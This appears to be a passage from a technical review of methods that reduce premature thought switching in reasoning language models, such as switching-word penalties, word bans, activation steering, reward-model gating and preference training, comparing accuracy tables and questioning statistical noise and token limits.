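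In an experiment by Liao and colleagues, Qwen3-8B sometimes abandoned correct work and often failed to correct errors. The researchers took a model's own correct solutions to AIME problems, removed the sentences that stated the answer outright, and used the rest to start a new trace. In half of the tests, they also changed the answer by 1 or 10 wherever it still appeared in the working. They then added "Alternatively" and let the model continue. Qwen3-8B ended with a wrong answer 29% of the time after correct working and 63% of the time after altered working. The 7B R1 distillation's errors were more one-sided, at 5% after correct working and 72% after altered working. Because the added word prompted both models to reconsider, these are not the rates at which they would make such errors on their own.

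Whether models backtrack too much or too little can also depend on the kind of question. *Reasoning modes*, a web page about research on distilled models, reports that backtracking hurts on factual questions, where the models do too much of it by default, and helps on arithmetic with altered rules, where they do too little.

A model that often doubts itself can still stick with a wrong line, because it may doubt the wrong thing. The 70B model in Yang and colleagues' tests reconsidered details of an unrelated problem without checking whether it was solving the right one. It could have recognised the mistake if asked, so in that case it failed less because it couldn't judge the line than because it didn't do so at the right time.

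## Can premature switching be reduced without losing useful corrections?

Premature switching can probably be reduced without losing useful corrections if a method can distinguish promising lines of reasoning from hopeless ones. Mildly penalizing switching words seems to do little harm but brings only small gains, and banning reflection words entirely lowers accuracy in models that learned to reason by imitation. The best results so far come from SteadyThought, which trains a model to finish lines that would have worked. It raised accuracy on AIME 2024 for all four models in its developers' main comparison, though a tight token limit may explain part of the gain.

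Methods that discourage every change of course will also block useful ones. By one of the definitions in *The Shape of Overthinking*, 93% to 96% of correct AIME 2024 traces contained backtracking. Huang and colleagues counted 82 drafts that reflection corrected and 22 that it made wrong, so a method that blocked half of each would have saved 11 right answers and lost 41 corrections.

### Penalising switching words

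At each position in a trace, a language model gives every possible next token a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Wang and colleagues, who introduced the underthinking score, also proposed lowering the scores of words like "alternatively" near the start of each thought. They call this the thought switching penalty, or TIP. If $z_{t,v}$ is the score of token $v$ at position $t$, the current thought began at position $\Psi$, and $\hat V$ is the set of switching tokens, the new score is

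$$\hat z_{t,v} = \begin{cases} z_{t,v}-\alpha & \text{if } v\in\hat V \text{ and } t<\Psi+\beta,\\ z_{t,v} & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

With $\alpha$ set to 3 and $\beta$ to 600, the penalty lasts for the first 600 tokens of each thought. QwQ abandoned its promising first thought on the ellipse problem after 411 tokens, when the penalty would still have applied.

A token's probability is proportional to $e^{z}$, so subtracting 3 divides its weight by $e^3$, or about 20. If the switching words together have probability $p$, the penalty changes this to

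$$p' = \frac{p\,e^{-3}}{1-p+p\,e^{-3}}.$$

A 40% chance of switching falls to about 3%, but a 99% chance falls only to 83%, so a switch that was already very likely will usually still happen.

The penalty's effect builds up over a thought. Suppose a model starts 20 paragraphs within the 600 tokens and, without the penalty, has a 5% chance of switching at each. The penalty lowers its chance of switching at least once from 64% to about 5%. The penalty applies equally to good and bad thoughts, so a model that has started on a hopeless method may continue with it for several hundred more tokens.

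The developers tested TIP with 32 responses per problem:

| Model and problems | Accuracy without TIP | Accuracy with TIP | Change in switching words |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B-Preview, AIME 2024 | 38.3% | 44.1% | −14% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B, AIME 2024 | 61.4% | 64.1% | −45% |
| DeepSeek-R1, AIME 2024 | 73.8% | 74.8% | −59% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, GPQA Diamond | 57.6% | 59.1% | −65% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview, MATH-500 level 5 | 83.1% | 83.7% | −55% |

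QwQ's gain of 5.8 points on AIME is probably too large to be chance variation between runs, but R1's gain of one point could easily be chance. The largest gain came with the smallest reduction in switching, whereas larger reductions should tend to bring larger gains if less switching caused them. R1 had less room to improve, but QwQ had plenty of room on GPQA, where it used 65% fewer switching words and gained only 1.5 points.

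Wang and colleagues tried combinations of settings on 60 problems from AIME 2022 and 2023 and chose the one with the highest accuracy. Accuracy ranged from 35.2% to 39.8%. Extending the chosen combination's penalty from 600 to 700 tokens lowered accuracy to 37.1%, which suggests that much of the variation was noise. They kept the same settings for all the models in the table, so tuning on the test problems can't explain those gains.

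Asking the model to persist worked less well. A prompt telling R1 to complete every idea lowered its AIME accuracy from 73.8% to 72.4%, and the average gap between switching words shrank from 580 tokens to 520. In a test by Zhang and colleagues, an instruction to explore each idea thoroughly raised the accuracy of the 1.5B R1 distillation only from 28.9% to 29.0%.

TIP adds almost no compute, but choosing the shortest of several responses works better when there is enough compute to generate them. Choosing the shortest of eight raised the 32B distillation's AIME accuracy from about 61% to 74.4%, compared with 64.1% for TIP alone. Combining the two methods gave 78.0%.

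### Banning words of reflection

NOWAIT goes further than TIP by making reflection words almost impossible to produce anywhere in the trace. Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"! Removing Thinking Tokens Improves Reasoning Efficiency*, built the list of words to suppress from those QwQ-32B often used on AIME 2025. It includes "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively", as well as "but", "however", "check", "maybe" and "now". For each model, they searched the vocabulary for every token containing one of these words, removed accidental matches such as "Ohio" (which contains "oh"), and gave the rest a very low score.

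The ban doesn't stop a model from checking its work. In one example, Qwen3-32B derived much the same algebra five times without the ban. Under the ban, it still discarded a false root and tested its solution in both equations, but it did each check only once.

On three sets of competition problems, the ban shortened traces from QwQ-32B, Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus and Qwen3-32B by 13% to 31%. The models' AIME accuracy changed by between −2.2 and +3.3 points, which is within the error expected from five runs on 30 problems.

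The 4B, 8B and 14B Qwen3 models, which learned by imitating larger ones, did much worse, losing more than 5 points on AIME 2024 and more than 12 on AIME 2025. The researchers suggest that distilled models like these depend more on these words because they learned to reason from traces full of them. Size could also explain the difference, but Phi-4-Reasoning-Plus held up well with only 14 billion parameters, which favours the researchers' explanation.

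Peng and colleagues, who developed SteadyThought, found a similar split when they tested NOWAIT in 2026. On AIME 2024, NOWAIT lowered accuracy by 5.4 points for the 1.5B R1 distillation, 6.3 for Qwen3-8B and 11.2 for the 14B R1 distillation, while Qwen3-32B gained 0.4. Because two groups reported the same pattern, the harm to distilled models is among the better-supported results here.

The ban also makes some models that reason about images less accurate. Kimi-VL-A3B-Thinking wrote 60% less on one set of visual problems, but its accuracy fell from 34.8% to 27.5%.

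### Steering activations instead of words

When researchers penalise particular words, models can express the same doubt in others. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *SEAL*, found that lowering the scores of "wait" and "alternatively" led models to write more steps that reflected or switched in other phrases, such as "let me double-check". SEAL therefore changes the model's activations, in four steps:

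1. The model solves 1,000 training problems, and a program splits its traces at blank lines.
2. Keyword rules label each piece as execution (ordinary working), reflection or transition (a change of approach).
3. At one layer of the model, the researchers record the activations at the blank line after each piece. They average these for execution, $\bar H_E$, and for reflection and transition together, $\bar H_{RT}$. The difference, $S=\bar H_E-\bar H_{RT}$, is the steering vector.
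4. Whenever the model ends a piece of a new trace, the program replaces its activations $H$ with $H+\alpha S$, which makes ordinary working more likely to follow.

*To Reason but Not to Stop* (2026), which uses SEAL as a baseline, notes that SEAL intervenes only at these boundaries.

Steering the 7B R1 distillation to reduce both reflection and transition raised its accuracy on MATH-500 from 85.8% to 89.4%, while steering it to reduce execution lowered accuracy to 65.0%. Stronger steering produced fewer reflections and switches, but accuracy was not highest when they were fewest.

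SEAL's headline gain is 11 points, for the 1.5B distillation on MATH-500. That test used greedy decoding, in which the model always writes the most probable token. Small models easily get stuck in loops this way. With ordinary random sampling, SEAL raised accuracy by only 1.7 points, from 79.9% to 81.6%. The steered model scored 78.0% with greedy decoding, slightly below the unsteered model with sampling, so most of the 11-point gain probably came from escaping loops.

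A steering vector built from mathematics may not suit every subject. In the sampled tests, it improved programming scores by 2.6 to 6.6 points across three models. But when Peng and colleagues applied SEAL to three sets of commonsense, medical and multi-step reading questions, Qwen3-8B's average accuracy fell from 72.8% to 35.5%. On the medical questions, it fell from 79.9% to 24.8%, although the traces were only 9% shorter. A drop this large could also come from a fault in the setup, so another group should repeat the test.

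### Judging a thought before intervening

SmartSwitch, which Zhang and colleagues introduced in October 2025, tries to intervene only when a model leaves a promising thought. When the model writes a switching phrase, a process reward model, which is a second model trained to rate steps of reasoning as well as final answers, scores the thought being left. If the score is above 0.7, SmartSwitch deletes the switch, returns to the end of that thought and adds a prompt to explore it further. The prompt begins with "Wait", one of the words that NOWAIT bans. SmartSwitch can intervene up to three times per problem.

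The reported gains are the largest of any method here. On AIME 2024, accuracy rose from 28.9% to 40.0% for the 1.5B R1 distillation and from 79.5% to 86.7% for QwQ-32B. Solving a problem also took 14% to 35% less time, including the time for scoring, although the scoring model requires extra memory.

But the gains depend on one exact threshold. The table shows the change in AIME 2024 accuracy from the unmodified model, in percentage points. Each model scored the same at a threshold of 0.69 as at 0.71.

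| Model | Change at 0.70 | Change at 0.69 or 0.71 |
|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | +11.1 | +1.1 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | +11.2 | −12.2 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | +7.0 | +0.3 |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-32B | +4.1 | −9.3 |
| QwQ-32B | +7.2 | −6.2 |

Moving the threshold by 0.01 should affect only the few thoughts that score close to it. It is hard to explain why that would lower a model's score by 7 to 23 points, or why all five models would peak at the same value. At 0.69 and 0.71, three of the five score well below their unmodified versions.

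Each SmartSwitch score also corresponds to a whole number of problems out of 30. Zhang and colleagues describe the scores as averages over 32 responses per problem, but such averages would rarely all be whole numbers of problems. If the scores come from single runs, the 1.5B model's gain is about three problems.

Judging thoughts first is still a reasonable idea. When the program intervened at every switch, up to the same limit of three, the 1.5B model's accuracy on AIME 2025 fell from 20.0% to 18.9%. Accuracy was between 21.1% and 24.8% with three other scoring models, and 36.7% with the chosen one. A good scorer may help, but these results don't show how much.

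Zeng, Yang and Wang (2025), in *Reflective Confidence*, take the opposite approach and prompt the model to reflect more when its confidence drops. Their program averages the model's confidence in its next tokens over a sliding window. When the average falls below a threshold set from earlier traces, the program pauses the trace and asks the model to find and correct its mistake.

The test used Qwen3-8B on AIME 2025, with a vote over many traces. Accuracy was 83.3% with the guided review, 76.7% when the model rewrote its last sentence, and 73.3% when the program discarded the low-confidence traces. The guided review led by only two or three problems. Individual traces give a larger sample, and 65.8% of those that received a guided review ended correctly, compared with 35.4% of those that restarted from the last sentence. There is no comparison with traces that dropped below the threshold and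 continued without intervention, some of which would have recovered anyway.

### Training a model to finish promising thoughts

SteadyThought moves the judgement into training, so the finished model needs no scorer or list of banned words. Peng and colleagues build the training data from the model's own traces:

1. The model answers Olympiad-level problems, and a program divides each trace into thoughts, using switching phrases and jumps in entropy.
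2. The model completes each thought with words of switching and reflection suppressed, which is the completion test described earlier.
3. If the completion reaches the right answer, it becomes the preferred continuation. The rejected continuation is what the model originally wrote after that thought.
4. Training makes the preferred continuation more likely relative to the rejected one.

Let $Q$ be the question, $T_i$ the thought, $y_w$ the preferred continuation and $y_l$ the rejected one. If $\pi_\theta$ is the model being trained and $|y|$ is the length of a continuation in tokens, the loss is

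$$\mathcal L=-\mathbb E\left[\log\sigma\left(\frac{\beta}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid Q,T_i)-\frac{\beta}{|y_l|}\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid Q,T_i)-\gamma\right)\right].$$

Each fraction is $\beta$ times the average log-probability per token, so the formula compares how readily the model would write each continuation. The function $\sigma$ converts the difference into a number between 0 and 1, and the loss is small only if the preferred continuation's fraction exceeds the other's by a margin, $\gamma$.

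For the 1.5B model, $\beta$ is 2 and $\gamma$ is 1. If the preferred continuation averages −0.5 per token and the rejected one −0.4, the value inside $\sigma$ is 2 × (−0.1) − 1 = −1.2, and the loss is about 1.46. If training moves the averages to −0.3 and −1.0, the value becomes 0.4 and the loss falls to about 0.51.

Dividing by length matters because the preferred continuation is usually much shorter. DPO, a well-known alternative, doesn't divide by length, and when Peng and colleagues used it to train Qwen3-8B on the same pairs, the model's AIME traces barely shortened. Training the 1.5B model only to imitate the preferred completions shortened its traces but lowered its AIME accuracy from 27.5% to 20.8%. With SteadyThought's loss, accuracy rose to 30.8%.

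The labels are imperfect. The completion test has no control, so some thoughts pass only because the model could have solved the problem from scratch. Some rejected continuations may also have reached the right answer, since the method as described rejects whatever followed a promising thought. Because the preferred completions contain so few words of checking, the model might learn to check less in general.

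After training on English problems, Qwen3-8B wrote 58% fewer tokens on a Chinese mathematics test, and its accuracy rose from 86.0% to 88.4%. The training therefore did more than teach it to avoid certain English words.

Creating the completions takes about 105 million tokens for Qwen3-8B, but only has to be done once. The trained model uses about 2,100 fewer tokens per question, averaged over four test sets, so it saves as many tokens as the completions required after about 50,000 questions. This estimate excludes generating the original traces and training the model.

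### Comparing the methods on the same problems

Peng and colleagues also ran TIP, NOWAIT and SEAL on the models they used for SteadyThought. The table gives accuracy on AIME 2024 over eight runs. The last two rows give averages across the four models.

| Model | Unmodified | TIP | NOWAIT | SEAL | SteadyThought |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 27.5% | 30.4% | 22.1% | 25.4% | 30.8% |
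| Qwen3-8B | 62.1% | 58.3% | 55.8% | 58.8% | 64.6% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 60.4% | 62.5% | 49.2% | 60.8% | 64.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.1% | 67.5% | 67.5% | 73.3% | 73.8% |
| Average accuracy | 54.3% | 54.7% | 48.6% | 54.6% | 58.4% |
| Average tokens | 10,307 | 10,296 | 8,029 | 9,446 | 7,744 |

On Qwen3-8B, any of the accuracy differences between the unmodified model and the three methods could be noise. The unmodified model got 149 of 240 attempts right (eight runs on 30 problems), compared with 140 with TIP, 134 with NOWAIT and 155 with SteadyThought, which also used 30% fewer tokens. With only 240 attempts, each score has a sampling error of about 3 percentage points, and each difference has an error of about 4.4.

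Pooling the four models reduces the error on a difference to a little over 2 points. SteadyThought's average gain of 4.2 points is about twice that error, and NOWAIT's average loss of 5.6 points is more than twice. TIP and SEAL made almost no difference on average. The error estimate treats every attempt as equally likely to succeed, which overstates the variation between runs, since models always solve some problems and never solve others. But all four models attempted the same 30 problems, and the results could differ on another set.

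TIP has some further support from other papers. Zhang and colleagues found that it raised the 1.5B distillation's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 28.9% to 31.3%, close to the 2.9-point gain in Peng and colleagues' test. In a test by SEAL's developers, a similar penalty on switching words alone lowered QwQ-32B-Preview's accuracy on MATH-500 by 0.2 points. TIP therefore seems fairly safe, but its large gain for QwQ on AIME hasn't carried over to other models.

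SteadyThought's largest gain in the comparison was on programming problems, where it raised Qwen3-8B's score from 71.8% to 83.2%. NOWAIT, TIP and SEAL raised the same model's score to between 80.3% and 83.4%, even though TIP shortened the model's responses by less than 1%. The unmodified model's score was therefore probably low for some reason unrelated to switching. Without the programming problems, SteadyThought's average gain for Qwen3-8B falls from 4.0 points to about 1.5.

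The token limit is a more general concern. Peng and colleagues stopped every response at 14,336 tokens, and many AIME traces need more. The NOWAIT experiments allowed 32,768 tokens, and the unmodified Qwen3-32B scored 81.3% on the same problems, compared with 67.1% in Peng and colleagues' test. Zhang and colleagues also used the higher limit and got 69.7% from the unmodified 14B distillation, compared with 60.4%. With SteadyThought, the two models scored 73.8% and 64.6%, less than they scored unmodified at the higher limit.

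Some of SteadyThought's gain may therefore come from traces that now finish before the token limit. In the polynomial example from the completion test, Qwen3-8B originally ran out of tokens after 11 thoughts. After training, it solved the problem in four thoughts and 7,413 tokens. Shortening traces isn't enough to raise accuracy, because NOWAIT shortened them nearly as much and lost accuracy. Whatever its source, SteadyThought's gain is useful to anyone working within a tight limit. To learn whether SteadyThought improves the reasoning itself, researchers would need to compare the trained and untrained models at a limit that neither often reaches.

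### Can the trained model still leave a bad line?

A model that has learned to persist might also persist with bad lines. To test this, Peng and colleagues had the trained models continue from the same wrong first thoughts as the original models, and again left them free to switch.

| Model | Right before training | Right after training | Tokens before | Tokens after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 13.2% | 20.3% | 7,838 | 5,468 |
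| Qwen3-8B | 23.5% | 26.6% | 9,830 | 6,783 |

Accuracy after a wrong start rose for both models, and their continuations were about 30% shorter. The rise in accuracy is good evidence against the simplest worry, that training makes a model follow any line to the end, because that should have lowered accuracy.

The test is weaker evidence that recovery improved. The untrained models wrote longer continuations and so were more likely to hit the token limit, which could explain some of the difference. Peng and colleagues also don't give the number of problems in their description of the test, so the 3-point gain for Qwen3-8B may be noise. A language model labeled the thoughts as wrong, so some of them may have been correct.

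A correct final answer also doesn't show whether the model recovered by dropping the bad line or by fixing a mistake and continuing with the same method. Either could be the better choice under the rule for switching given earlier.

The test also covers only the first thought. A model that recovers well from a bad start might still miss an error ten thoughts later or fail to correct a wrong candidate answer. Peng and colleagues report the test only for SteadyThought. Running it with TIP, NOWAIT and SEAL would show whether SteadyThought preserves more useful corrections than methods that suppress switching indiscriminately.

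### Keeping a right answer once the model has found it

None of these methods specifically protects a correct answer. One way to protect it is to stop the reasoning trace once the model reaches it. Outside an experiment there is no answer key, so a stopping rule has to rely on indirect signs, such as high confidence or agreement among several trial answers.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping in Large Reasoning Models*, compared ten such rules on five models and eight benchmarks. They generated each full trace once and replayed that same trace for every rule. They also counted the tokens spent on deciding whether to stop. No rule was consistently best, and the rules performed worst on programming and factual questions. After a forced stop, models sometimes kept reasoning inside the final answer.

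Stopping early can also cut off a correction. *Stop When Reasoning Converges* calls an exit premature if the answer at that point is wrong but the full trace would have ended right. If the full trace would also have ended wrong, stopping early doesn't lose a correct answer. *TERMINATOR* (2026), which trains a model to predict when the answer has appeared, acknowledges that harder problems may need reasoning after that point for self-correction. On GPQA, when an answer appeared early in the trace, it typically stopped much later.

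Lee and colleagues instead train the model to stay with correct answers. Their method, DASH, splits each trace at its candidate answers. It gives a part positive credit if that part ends in a correct answer and negative credit if it ends in a wrong one, so a single trace can receive both.

In the invented trace that goes from 41 to 41 to 47, the working before the first 41 gets a small positive credit. The check that confirms 41 gets a larger credit, and the passage leading to 47 gets a penalty that grows as the passage continues. Each further confirmation in a row would earn less, so the model would gain little reward from repeated rechecking. Oddly, the first check earns more than the derivation it confirms, but both get some credit, whereas an ordinary outcome reward would penalise them.

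For Nemotron-Nano-4B, a small reasoning model from NVIDIA, average accuracy on four sets of mathematics problems was as follows:

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 55.7% |
| GRPO | 57.0% |
| GRPO with DASH | 57.5% |
| Dr. GRPO | 58.1% |
| Dr. GRPO with DASH | 59.5% |

When Lee and colleagues added DASH to Dr. GRPO, accuracy rose on three of the four test sets but fell from 50.3% to 47.5% on AIME 2025. With GRPO, DASH also improved two models from other developers, by 1.5 and 4.1 points. Training with a simple bonus for short correct traces lowered the AIME 2024 score to 58.5%, from 60.5% with no extra training.

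The trained model still corrected itself. In its correct traces, it noticed and resolved a contradiction an average of 0.92 times per trace, compared with 0.47 after GRPO. Higher accuracy and more corrections are encouraging, but they don't show that the model changed fewer right answers to wrong ones. A direct test would compare the corruption rate before and after training.

*Confident First, Reflective Second* (2026), a paper on models that answer questions about video, explains how rewarding corrections too heavily weakens the incentive to get the first answer right. By the earlier formula for final accuracy, with repair rate $r$ and corruption rate $c$, each extra right first answer adds only $1-r-c$ right final answers, because reflection would have repaired some of the wrong ones anyway. The better a model is at repairs, the less an outcome reward encourages it to be right the first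 time. At the rates that Huang and colleagues measured, each extra right first answer adds about 0.88 right final answers. If reflection repaired 60% of wrong answers and spoiled 5% of right ones, it would add only 0.35.

Rewarding a model only for improving its answer could encourage it to start with a wrong one, since it could not earn the reward otherwise. SCoRe reduces this risk by also rewarding the first attempt.
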